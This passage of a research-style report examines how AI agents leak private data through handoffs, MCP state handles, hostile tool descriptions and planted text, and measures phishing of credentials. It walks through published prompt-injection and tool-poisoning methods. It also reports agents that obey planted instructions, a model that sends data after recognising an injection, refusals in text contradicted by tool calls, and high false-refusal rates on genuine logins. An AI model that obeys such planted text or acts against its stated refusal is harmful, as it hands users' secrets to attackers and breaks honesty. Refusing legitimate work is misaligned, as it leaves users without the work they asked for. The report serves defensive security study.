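|---|---|---|
| Write a Reddit post | 89 of 96 | 18 of 96 |
| Create a GitLab issue | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Comment on GitLab | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Add a product to a wish list | 1 of 26 | 1 of 26 |

Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that most leaks occur when the agent has to write a long text. This fits the explanation of open fields above, since a post or an issue has room for background that a wish list lacks. Writing the refund issue is therefore among the riskier tasks to give an agent, although 16 GitLab tasks are too few to estimate the leak rate precisely.

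An agent can also over-share without typing anything. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using three OpenAI models in 1,080 runs on the live Amazon and eBay sites. In one example, a divorced user with diabetes wants glucose test strips. One agent might search for test strips "for recently divorced women", while another searches only for test strips but then clicks on a filter for divorce party supplies. Both tell the shop about the divorce. The agents gave away about five times as much through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through text, so a check of text arguments would miss most of the over-sharing. Instructions to protect privacy did not stop it and sometimes made it worse.

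### Handoffs between agents

Developers often divide a job among several agents, such as one that plans, one that searches and one that writes. A handoff transfers a task from one agent to another, along with some or all of the conversation. The new agent needs to know what the user wants, and the simplest way to tell it is to forward everything. Li and Xu write that handoffs typically include the full conversation even when the new agent needs only a small piece of it for its part of the job.

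If the first agent writes a summary instead, what it passes on depends on which details its model selects as important. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the receiving agent can't distinguish what the first agent included on purpose from what it should have removed. The receiving agent then treats all of it as material for its own work, including its tool calls. In the refund example, the angry customer's name could pass from the assistant to a second agent that writes release notes, and from there to a public web page, even though the user never spoke to the second agent.

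*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined what popular frameworks for building such systems pass on when the developer adds no protection. It also measured how often messages between agents contained private data the task did not require.

| Framework | What it passes on by default | Runs with a leak in messages |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain 0.1 | The full context, to tools | 29% |
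| CrewAI 0.83 | The full context of the task, to other agents | 33% |
| AutoGPT 0.5 | Everything in memory, at every step | 35% |
| MetaGPT 0.8 | Each agent's messages, to every agent in the workflow | 28% |

None of the four filtered these transfers by default, so the developer had to do it. But the table covers old releases, and current versions may behave differently. A framework that leaves the choice to the developer also lets the developer forward everything, and the user can't see which setup is in use.

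The main experiment in *AgentLeak* used pairs of agents, one coordinating and one doing the work, on 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario had a store of private fields, typically 29, of which the task required about three. Five models, all from 2024, produced 4,979 usable runs. The final answer to the user contained an unneeded private field in 27.2% of the runs, while the messages between the agents contained one in 68.8%. In 41.7% of the runs, the leak was only in the internal messages or the shared memory, so a company that checked only its agents' answers would miss it. *AgentLeak* describes a scheduling agent that returned a proper appointment confirmation after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record.

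The results varied widely by model. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 96.2% with Mistral Large.

El Yagoubi and colleagues report a rate of around 30% in their framework table and 68.8% in their main result. They attribute the gap to simulated attacks, which only the main experiment included, but the rate in its runs without an attack was 69.3%. The gap must have some other cause, perhaps the choice of scenarios, so the 68.8% is better treated as a result for this benchmark than as an estimate for multi-agent systems in general.

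*AgentLeak* also defines a leak much more broadly than *AgentRaft*. It counts a private field in a message between two agents even if both run inside the same company's application and no outsider has received the data yet. This is reasonable because the message may stay in logs and memory, and the second agent may copy it into a tool call. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, the agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of cases, which is closer to the harm that users would worry about.

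Private data can reach more recipients when a developer divides the work among more agents, even if the overall rate of leakage hardly changes. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. When they added agents to the original pair, private data reached the added agents in up to 52.2% of cases. (The figure for the original pair is 0% by definition, since it had no added agents.) Their broader measure of leakage stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%.

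Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that the leak rate varied about 150-fold between frameworks when the arrangement was held constant. El Yagoubi and colleagues had found only small differences between frameworks and concluded that all of them shared the problem. The newer result suggests that a developer's choice of framework can greatly affect the leak rate.

### Reasons to forward everything

Developers have practical reasons to send more context than necessary. If one agent passes the whole conversation to another, the user doesn't have to repeat anything, and the work continues as if one assistant were doing it. Ordinary testing also pushes developers towards sending too much. A tool call that lacks a required value fails, and both the user and the developer notice, but an unnecessary value causes no error.

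The experiments confirm that withholding data reduces task success. When El Yagoubi and colleagues blocked unneeded fields in messages and memory, leaks there fell from 31.5 to 2.4% of cases, but task success also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures occurred in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data. The privacy instructions in Fu and Fu's study reduced task success far more, because they left the choice of what to omit to the models.

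Yet extra context can also make an agent worse at its job. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant personal information from the shopping requests, task success rose by up to 17.9%. Without the detail about the divorce, for example, the agent can't use it in a search and look for the wrong test strips. But the researchers removed the details by hand, and they knew which ones were irrelevant because they had designed the tasks. A developer who writes a handoff has to decide what to forward before any user has typed a request.

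## Are the state handles in the 2026 Model Context Protocol a new kind of secret?

A developer can cut unnecessary details from a tool call or a handoff, but an agent needs some values in its context to continue its work. State handles joined these values with the MCP edition released on 28 July 2026. That edition removed sessions, which servers could use to connect one call with the next. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls so that the server can find the stored state.

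The protocol's maintainers regard a handle as a name, like the number of a GitHub issue, while critics regard it as a credential that appears in the conversation. Which description fits depends on whether the server checks who is presenting the handle.

### A shopping basket before and after

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy shoes from a shop that offers its tools over MCP. Under the previous edition, the client opened the connection with a separate request, and the server could reply with a session ID. The client then attached that ID to every later request in a header. The shop could keep one basket per session, so the model only had to name the product:

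```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "add_item",
            "arguments": {"sku": "shoes"}}}
```

The proposal behind the change, known as SEP-2567, is by Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. In its main example, the model first calls a tool named `create_basket`. The server stores an empty basket and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, which enters the context. The model then copies it into each later call (shortened here):

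```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_item

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "add_item",
            "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3",
                          "sku": "shoes"}}}
```

The access token stays in its header in both versions. The identifier has moved from a header to an argument, which changes who can read it:

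| Reader | Session ID | Basket handle |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its provider | No | Yes |
| Host | Yes | Yes |
| Shop's server | Yes | Yes |
| Proxies that read only headers | Yes | No, unless the shop has the argument copied into a header |
| Saved conversation | No | Yes |
| Another agent after a handoff | No | Yes, if it receives the handle or the whole conversation |

Alexander accepts that handles will turn up in chat logs, in the prompts of other agents and possibly on other users' screens. Software that removes secrets from logs may not catch them, because the protocol has no special type for a handle and `basket_id` is an ordinary string. The host also has a reason to keep the handle in the context. If it summarises a long conversation and drops the handle, the model can no longer find the basket.

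### Why the maintainers removed sessions

The first reason for removing sessions was scaling. A busy service runs several copies of its server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. If one copy holds a session in memory, every later request in that session has to reach that copy unless all the copies share a session store. Madabhushi (2026) points out in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* that when two copies received requests in turn, a later request had a one-in-two chance of reaching the right one. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), any copy can now handle any request.

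The maintainers also argue that the model works better with state it can see. Alexander describes an agent that sends several helper agents to research products for one order. The helpers should fill the same basket, but each needs its own browser. They interfere with each other's browsing if they share a session, but get separate baskets if they don't. With handles, the first agent creates one basket and gives its identifier to all the helpers, and each helper opens its own browser.

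People can also see the handle. In Madabhushi's example of the old design, the `checkout` tool takes no arguments, so neither a log nor an approval prompt shows which basket the agent is about to pay for. The handle therefore helps users who check tool calls before approving them.

The third argument is that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, as Claude's web application did until recently, so a basket tied to the session was lost before the model could add a second item. Most desktop applications started one session at launch and kept it until the user quit, so separate conversations could share a basket. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that instructions from one conversation could then influence another. Although the old design hid the session identifier from the model, it could still mix data from separate conversations.

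Few servers seem to have depended on sessions. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, whose code a language model classified. In 90%, the application never referred to the session ID, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. The official servers of Linear, Notion, GitHub and Stripe already had tools that return an identifier that other tools accept. The refund issue's number works the same way. Knowing the number isn't enough to open the issue, because GitHub also checks whether the person has access to the private repository.

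### The critics' case

Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, warns that a handle, unlike the old session ID, can travel with the conversation into a Jira ticket, a Slack message or a shared transcript, and that anyone who has the string can then gain access. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, published by VentureBeat in September, argues that an attacker can use prompt injection to read or plant a handle.

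Neither case requires the attacker to break into the server. In the first, the attacker obtains the user's handle and sends it to the server. In the second, a hostile tool result supplies an identifier that the attacker controls, and the user's agent continues its work with that identifier instead of the user's.

Pik and Kale both describe the danger more broadly than their own advice supports. Pik recommends checking that the person using a handle created it, and Kale recommends validating the handle on every request. If a server does this, reading the handle is not enough to gain access. The remaining disagreement is about whether thousands of separate developers will write that check correctly.

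Pik also makes the old arrangement look safer than it was. The article describes session IDs as bound to the user and validated centrally, but the previous edition's security guidance, Model Context Protocol (2025), only recommended binding them to a user. Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells software for monitoring agents on employees' computers, where the article says the new risks lie. The article opens with an incident in which an agent read 340 unrelated files, but that incident did not involve a handle.

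Akamai also sells security products, but its researchers take a more balanced view. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri count the end of protocol-level session hijacking as an improvement. They warn that developers now have to build their own replacement for protocol-level sessions, and that predictable identifiers could let an attacker take over another user's workflow.

### Binding, expiry and unguessable values

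Suppose an attacker with an account at the shop finds `bsk_a1b2c3` in a shared transcript and calls `checkout` with that handle and their own access token. If the server looks up the basket by the handle alone, the call succeeds. The handle has worked as a credential, even though the server also required a valid login.

To prevent this, the server can bind the handle to the user by storing the basket under a combined key, `<user_id>:<handle>`. It takes the user ID from the verified access token, never from anything the model writes. Separate rules require the server to check that the token was meant for it. The attacker's request then leads to a key that doesn't exist. Madabhushi advises giving the same error whether the basket is missing or belongs to someone else, so that the attacker can't confirm that it exists.

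Binding also stops the planted handle from working, because the user's agent would be presenting the attacker's basket ID with the user's token, and the two don't match. But binding does not protect the user if planted text gets the agent to check out the user's own basket, because the token and handle then match. Sessions did not prevent this either.

Strict binding would stop a user from sharing state with a colleague, which Alexander claims is one of the advantages of handles, because the server would reject everyone except the creator. To allow sharing, the server would need a list of permitted users for each basket. Google Docs can use such a list to let people pass around a document's address without opening the document to everyone who sees it.

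A server without user accounts can't bind a handle to anyone. There the handle is a bearer token, and Alexander says so, comparing it to a password-reset link. Two safeguards remain:

- **Unguessable values.** Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of randomness, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. An attacker trying a billion values a second would need more than $10^{21}$ years on average to find a particular handle. A server that numbers its baskets 1, 2, 3 has no such protection.
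- **Expiry.** Randomness doesn't help once someone has read the handle, so the server should also limit how long it works. A basket might expire after 24 hours without activity. An attacker who reads the handle sooner can still use it until then.

It is unclear how many servers are in this position. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026, and notes that the protocol does not require authentication by default. Kale does not report how many of those services lacked authentication or how many issue handles. The danger is smaller for a local server that communicates only with its host, because an outsider who learns a handle cannot call the server directly.

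### What developers must do

SEP-2567 requires the removal of sessions but makes none of these safeguards compulsory. Alexander labels the advice on handles non-normative, so a server can ignore it and still conform to the protocol, and explains that the protocol can't enforce rules about something it doesn't define. The advice, which is sound, is for servers with authentication to check the handle together with the caller's identity on every call, and for servers without it to use random handles with limited lifetimes.

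The final specification's page on tools, by Model Context Protocol, repeats this advice in a section also marked non-normative, which describes a handle on an authenticated server as "a name, not a capability". The firmer wording is in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. It resembles the earlier guidance on session IDs, with one requirement weakened:

| Safeguard | Session IDs, November 2025 | State handles, July 2026 |
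|---|---|---|
| Verify every request, if the server uses authorization | Required | Required |
| Do not accept the identifier as proof of identity | Required | Required |
| Make the identifier hard to guess | Required | Recommended |
| Bind it to the user | Recommended | Recommended |
| Make it expire | Suggested | Suggested |

The second rule forbids a server from skipping the login because the caller has a valid handle. But a server could verify the caller's token, open whichever basket the caller names, and arguably still comply. Only the recommendation to bind handles addresses that mistake directly. The page on tools requires "proper access controls" but doesn't define them for handles.

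The same edition is stricter about `requestState`, data that a server can send the client when the server needs more input and that the client returns when it repeats the call. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers must treat this data as if an attacker controlled it. Developers would be wise to treat a handle the same way, since it also comes back through software that the server doesn't control.

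### Known flaws and reported misuse

Even the maintainers' own software has lacked the ownership check. In July 2026, a public vulnerability database listed two such flaws in the official Python kit for building MCP servers, both under the old session design.

The first flaw affected servers that used sessions over HTTP and required a login. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the kit found the session by its ID without checking whether the caller had created it. Anyone with a valid login of their own and someone else's session ID could send messages in that session, and could also read the replies on the newer of the two affected transports. The IDs were random, so an attacker had to find one, for example in a log. The critics fear nearly the same attack with handles, but this one was possible even though the model couldn't see the session ID.

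The repair shows that binding can go wrong even when a developer attempts it. The corrected version records which application created the session, but it records which user did so only if the server's token-checking code supplies that information. If the code leaves out the user, the server does not separate people who use the same hosted application, although it still separates that application from others.

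The second flaw involved task IDs, which let a client return for the result of a long-running job and so serve the same purpose as a basket handle. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) describes an experimental feature that let any connected client read or cancel other clients' tasks. The server would list all the task IDs on request, so an attacker didn't need to obtain one beforehand. Developers had to switch the feature on, so most servers were probably not at risk. The July edition dropped the listing function because, without sessions, servers could not safely limit the list to the right client.

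As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker misusing a state handle. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-52869* also records no attack traffic for the older session flaw, but cautions that this is not evidence of safety. The new edition of the protocol is only four months old, and misuse may be hard to notice because a server that doesn't check ownership accepts a call with someone else's handle like any other.

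## How can a tool or a planted text draw secrets out through an agent?

A server that checks who owns a state handle makes a stolen handle useless. But an agent's context usually contains other things worth stealing, and its tools can fetch more. An attacker may be able to get these without breaking into the host or the server, either by influencing what the model writes in its next tool call or by running the service that receives the call.

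Published attacks come from three kinds of people, who start with different powers:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the agent must already have | How the data leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a tool | The tool's description, argument names, results and code | Private data in its context, or another tool that can fetch some | In a call to the attacker's tool, or through another tool that the attacker's description misdirects |
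| Author of a text the agent reads | The text, and an address that can receive data | A tool that reads the text, access to private data, and a tool that sends data out | Through a legitimate tool, such as e-mail |
| Operator that keeps what it receives | Its own service and records | A task that needs the tool | In the arguments of ordinary calls |

One company can have more than one of these roles, since the publisher of a remote tool often operates it too. The distinction between roles matters for defence because vetting tools before installation can keep out a hostile publisher, but not a malicious comment on a web page that a legitimate tool fetches.

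### Hostile tools

Through a tool's description, the publisher can address the model before the user does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that a model chooses tools from their descriptions alone, so it can't check them against the code. (The malicious skills described earlier exploit the same gap.)

In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* showed that a tool's description alone could make a model hand over the user's conversation. Trail of Bits described the tool as a text checker and included an instruction to pass it the entire conversation once a certain everyday phrase came up. The user could chat normally until the phrase appeared. The tool's server then received every message so far as an argument. The attack needed no second tool and no flaw in the host's code. A tool that is inactive most of the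 time is hard to notice, and Trail of Bits warned that it could collect conversations for weeks or months.

Those conversations may well contain pasted keys. The article shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate.

A month later, Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, showed that a hostile tool may not need written instructions. Pearcy, who works for the security company HiddenLayer, built a tool that added two numbers. Its schema also had arguments that the calculation never used, with names that referred to the agent's internal data. Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled them in, which gave the tool the conversation, the system prompt, and the inputs and results of earlier calls to other servers' tools. The servers never communicated, but the model passed data between them, which violated MCP's principle that one server should not see into another.

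This data was probably real, although models sometimes invent text to fill a gap. The system prompt closely resembled versions that were already public, and the model's reasoning resembled what Claude displayed to the user. However, Pearcy found that the model did not respond the same way every time.

Pearcy advised developers of MCP clients to block tools that have unused parameters. This could work for a local tool whose code the host can read, but a remote server gives the host only the schema, which doesn't show whether the server uses a parameter.

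### A trusted tool as the way out

A hostile tool can draw out data without receiving it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) describes an agent with two MCP servers. A legitimate server let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and the attacker's server offered a harmless-looking trivia tool.

The trivia tool's description contained instructions for how the model should use the WhatsApp server. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history. The agent didn't need to call the trivia tool for this to happen. The data left through the user's own WhatsApp account, so sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the agent reads messages with the user's access.

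The first of the user's two chances to stop this came at installation, when some hosts displayed a tool's description. The attacker's server therefore showed an innocent description at first and replaced it after the user had approved the tool, a trick known as a rug pull. Hosts did not tell users about such changes.

The second chance was the dialog in which Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message. It showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen text was further along the same line, out of view, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have revealed it. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) responded that hosts should show users the original descriptions, alert them to any change, and stop hiding scrollbars.

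### Planted text and legitimate tools

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the hostile server. The attacker only sent the user a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed the user's chats, that message entered the context, and the agent sent the user's contacts to the attacker.

The attack was harder to carry out through a message, where wording that had worked in a tool description failed until the researchers adapted it. They suggest that training may teach models to give tool results, such as messages, less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context.

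In *Mind Your Server*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied planted text on a larger scale and named the method a parasitic toolchain attack. They assume an attacker who cannot tamper with the host, the model, any server or the traffic between them, and who doesn't know which tools the victim has. The attacker can only publish text where an agent may find it and provide an address for the stolen data.

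In their main example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a topic, and one of the posts contains instructions for AI assistants. The agent follows them, reading a local configuration file that contains API keys and e-mailing its contents to the attacker. The user still receives the requested posts. The tools for reading posts, reading files and sending e-mail all work as their developers intended.

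Zhao and colleagues looked at how common suitable tools were by collecting 1,360 MCP servers, with 12,230 tools between them, from two public directories and a list on GitHub. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and the researchers checked its work and ran the relevant tools in a real host. They found 1,062 tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%) that an attacker could use for at least one step of an attack. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Some could do more than one of these.

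These percentages count abilities rather than flaws, so they include an e-mail tool because it can send e-mail. The percentages may be too low, because about 30% of the servers required accounts with other services that the researchers could not easily obtain. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so the danger usually arises when a user combines servers.

The protocol's maintainers also describe risk as a property of the whole session, since users routinely mix tools from several servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

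Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor. Nine leaked private data at least once, but only three leaked in six or more of their ten attempts. The chain that never leaked data required the agent to go from a web page to work plans to the name of a music collection, which apparently made too little sense as a task.

Results also depended on the model. In further tests with one chain and three hosts, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 45 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in most of theirs.

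Zhao and colleagues nevertheless blame the design of MCP more than the models. They identify two missing protections:

- **Isolation between context and tools.** Nothing separates the text that a tool retrieves from the instructions that determine the next tool call.
- **Least privilege.** This is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. In the example, a request to look up posts runs with access to local files and e-mail as well.

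The diagnosis convincingly explains why the damage can be so large. If the agent could not reach files or e-mail while reading posts, the planted text would achieve little with any model. But two models never leaked even without these protections, so the model's training clearly affects how often an attack succeeds. The protections matter most when that training fails to stop an attack.

### The confused deputy

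The planted post leads the agent to use its existing access to the user's files on the attacker's behalf, without giving the attacker any new access. Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy*, long before language models could call tools.

Hardy's story comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file. The customer didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

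Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file. Nobody stole a password, and the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

An agent can be in the same position. Suppose a contractor may file issues in the billing repository from the refund example but can't see the company's other private repositories. GitHub refuses if the contractor requests a file from one of those. But if the contractor writes an issue that gets the agent to request the file, the request carries the developer's token. GitHub then returns the file if the token covers that repository, because the request looks the same as one the developer wanted. The attack works without the contractor ever seeing the token,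 so keeping the token in a header, outside the model's context, doesn't prevent it.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

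This remedy is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, but no line of code in a language model shows whether the developer's request or the contractor's issue led to a particular tool call. Willison similarly argues that models are extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks because they trust any text that sounds convincing.

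### Operators that keep what they receive

The operator of a tool server can learn a lot about users without deceiving the agent. *IntentMiner* (2025) describes a "semi-honest" operator, whose server runs every tool correctly but who also studies the calls. The calls can reveal what the user is trying to do, even though the server never sees what the user typed. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) finds that a record of tool calls can also reveal lasting personal attributes that the user never disclosed and the task did not require.

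Suppose a user asks for directions to the same dialysis clinic three mornings a week. The map service needs the address each time, so no single call contains anything unnecessary. Under the definition from Lin and colleagues discussed earlier, the agent has over-exposed nothing. Yet the calls together strongly suggest that the user or someone close to them has kidney disease. Sending less data per call reduces this problem but can't remove it.

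The operator mostly learns about the user's life from these calls. It gets a secret only if a call contains one, for example when the model copies a pasted token into an argument. The operator then receives, without asking, the kind of data that a hostile publisher has to trick the model into sending. The user can't tell from watching the agent whether the operator deletes the call or keeps it for years, because the agent sends the same call either way.

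### What hosts have changed since

Trail of Bits, HiddenLayer and Invariant Labs gave their demonstrations in April and May 2025, and the models and hosts have changed since then.

ChatGPT now has a defence against the rug pull. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a company's workspace uses a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. Later changes by the server's developer take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. For large companies and educational institutions, ChatGPT shows the differences and leaves new actions off.

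Public plugins have a similar check. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked on OpenAI's forum why a small change to a tool's description had not reached ChatGPT. The reply was that ChatGPT stores a reviewed snapshot, and that a new description requires a new review.

A snapshot would have stopped the swap in the WhatsApp demonstration. It does not cover the server's code or the results its tools return, both of which the publisher can change without editing the description. It also depends on a reviewer recognising a hostile description.

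Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have also been able to choose when connected apps ask for permission. OpenAI lists three options: always, before making changes, or only before important changes. The last two may miss some leaks, because a search changes nothing but still sends the search phrase to the app's operator.

In the security guide for its code editor, VS Code, Microsoft now advises users to check a tool's actual inputs, not only the agent's explanation of them. This advice closely fits the WhatsApp case. But even the Manual permissions setting doesn't prompt for every action, and once a user trusts a project, the MCP servers in its configuration files can start without another prompt.

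Other hosts changed more slowly. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven hosts in November 2025 and found that five did not check tool descriptions before giving them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline, a programming assistant, showed every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. Invariant Labs had exploited the same weakness seven months earlier.

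The protocol lets a server label its tools, for instance as read-only or able to contact the outside world. A hostile server can mislabel its tools, so under the specification, hosts should not trust the labels unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that, in practice, most hosts trust a server once a user has installed it.

### Who checks a tool's description?

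*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested eleven agent frameworks, including LangChain, and direct use of OpenAI's API in July 2026. The tests combined these twelve set-ups with 18 models and 45 scenarios in which a tool's publisher was hostile. None of the set-ups deliberately checked tool descriptions.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests that produced a result. This figure includes cases where the agent made a suspicious call but there was no proof that a secret had left. The researchers confirmed that the planted secret reached their server in 255 cases, or about 2.8% of the tests. The real rate of theft could be higher, because many of the hostile tools in the study only recorded a call without sending anything on.

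The attacks' success rate depended far more on the model than on the framework. It ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve framework set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published attacks, so newer models' training data may have included similar examples, and these models could do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

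A low failure rate also does not always show good judgement. DeepSeek-R1 failed only 3.6% of these tests, but it leaked in 25 of 30 attempts in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The difference in attacks may explain the gap. However, Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models completed the tasks without an attack, and a model that makes few tool calls will look safe.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, because hosts running the same model gave different results. Their evidence is weaker than the comparison of frameworks, since they tried only four attacks on each host, and Cursor, which failed all four, was using its own default selection of models. But they tested finished applications, which can add warnings and approval dialogs that a framework lacks, so the host may matter more to an ordinary user than the comparison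 of frameworks suggests.

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they named a related tool. Some of the attacks it missed were not in the description, so even a much better description scanner would miss them.

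They sent five reports about the missing checks to four organisations, all of which rejected them:

| Software | Reason for rejecting the report |
|---|---|
| MCP's software development kit | The host should review tool calls |
| LangChain (two reports) | The library should pass on exactly what the server provides |
| Microsoft's AutoGen | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
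| Haystack | Users should vet a server as they would any outside service |

LangChain replied to one report that the library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Haystack's maker also promised clearer documentation. Each answer is defensible, since a library can't know which servers a developer has good reason to trust. But these answers leave the check to hosts and users, and most hosts treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it.

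### Filters on the final answer

Some companies check an agent's final answer for private data before the user sees it. This can stop the agent from showing one customer's details to another, but it can't stop any of the attacks above, because the agent sends the data in a tool call before it writes the answer. In the parasitic toolchain example, the final answer is a list of social media posts, which would pass this check.

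Judging systems by their answers can even favour the wrong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues found unneeded private data in 43.2% of final answers from single agents, a higher rate than for the pairs of agents described earlier. An audit of answers would therefore prefer the pairs, even though their internal messages leaked far more often than their answers. (The single-agent figure counts only answers, so it leaves out whatever those agents put in tool calls.)

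A model's refusal in text also doesn't guarantee that its tool calls are safe. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its text while its tool calls carried it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found the same mismatch. In the worst cases, the models took the unsafe action for 66% of the requests that they refused in ordinary chat. Both studies concern harmful requests, not stolen data, so they are only indirect evidence about exfiltration. But in Shaikh and Montaruli's work with a hostile tool, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the prompt injection in four of its ten failures and then sent the data anyway.

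A filter has to examine the tool call before the host sends it. Searching the call for exact matches is not enough to protect personal information. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) distinguishes data that an observer can recover word for word from data whose meaning survives in other words, and warns that tests for exact matches can make frequent leaks look like a low risk. Exact matching works better for API keys, because a paraphrased key is useless to an attacker.

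## How often do models give credentials to a deceptive recipient?

A fake login page can steal credentials without a planted instruction, unlike most of the attacks above, which work only if the model follows one. The user wants to sign in and the page has a password field, so filling it in looks like an ordinary step of the task. The attack succeeds if the model doesn't notice that the page is fake.

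In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give credentials to a deceptive recipient. They gave seven models invented accounts at 15 fictional services, such as banks, health services and government offices, and ran the tests in a local sandbox. The models could open a page, submit a login or another form and, in the inbox tests, reply to an e-mail. Each action is a tool call, so a model that gives away a password writes it as a tool argument.

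| Setting | What the agent has to do | Phishing scenarios | Genuine scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Sign in to a named service at an address the user supplies | 256 | 256 |
| Autonomous | Deal with an inbox, with no request to sign in anywhere | 128 | 128 |
| Recovery | Deal with an inbox where the phishing message usually concerns something that really needs doing | 832 | 192 |

In the directed and autonomous settings, each phishing scenario has a legitimate counterpart with the same service and style of request. The researchers counted a leak only when the simulator's log showed account data arriving at a phishing page, and they ignored the agent's own report of its actions.

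### Leaks and false refusals

The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submits at least one piece of account data to the phishing page. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine runs in which the agent submits no form, whether it refuses openly or stops.

Suppose three agents each face 100 phishing pages and 100 genuine ones:

| Agent | Leak rate | False-refusal rate | Balanced accuracy |
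|---|---|---|---|
| Never signs in | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always signs in | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Checks the address, with some mistakes | 20% | 10% | 85% |

Judged by leak rate alone, the best agent is the one that never signs in, which is useless to anyone who wants to pay a bill. Balanced accuracy combines the two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{leak rate}) + (1 - \text{false-refusal rate})}{2}$$

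An agent that can't tell the two kinds of page apart scores 50%, however bold or timid it is.

### Results for seven models

Every model leaked in both settings. These are averages over three runs.

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
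| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
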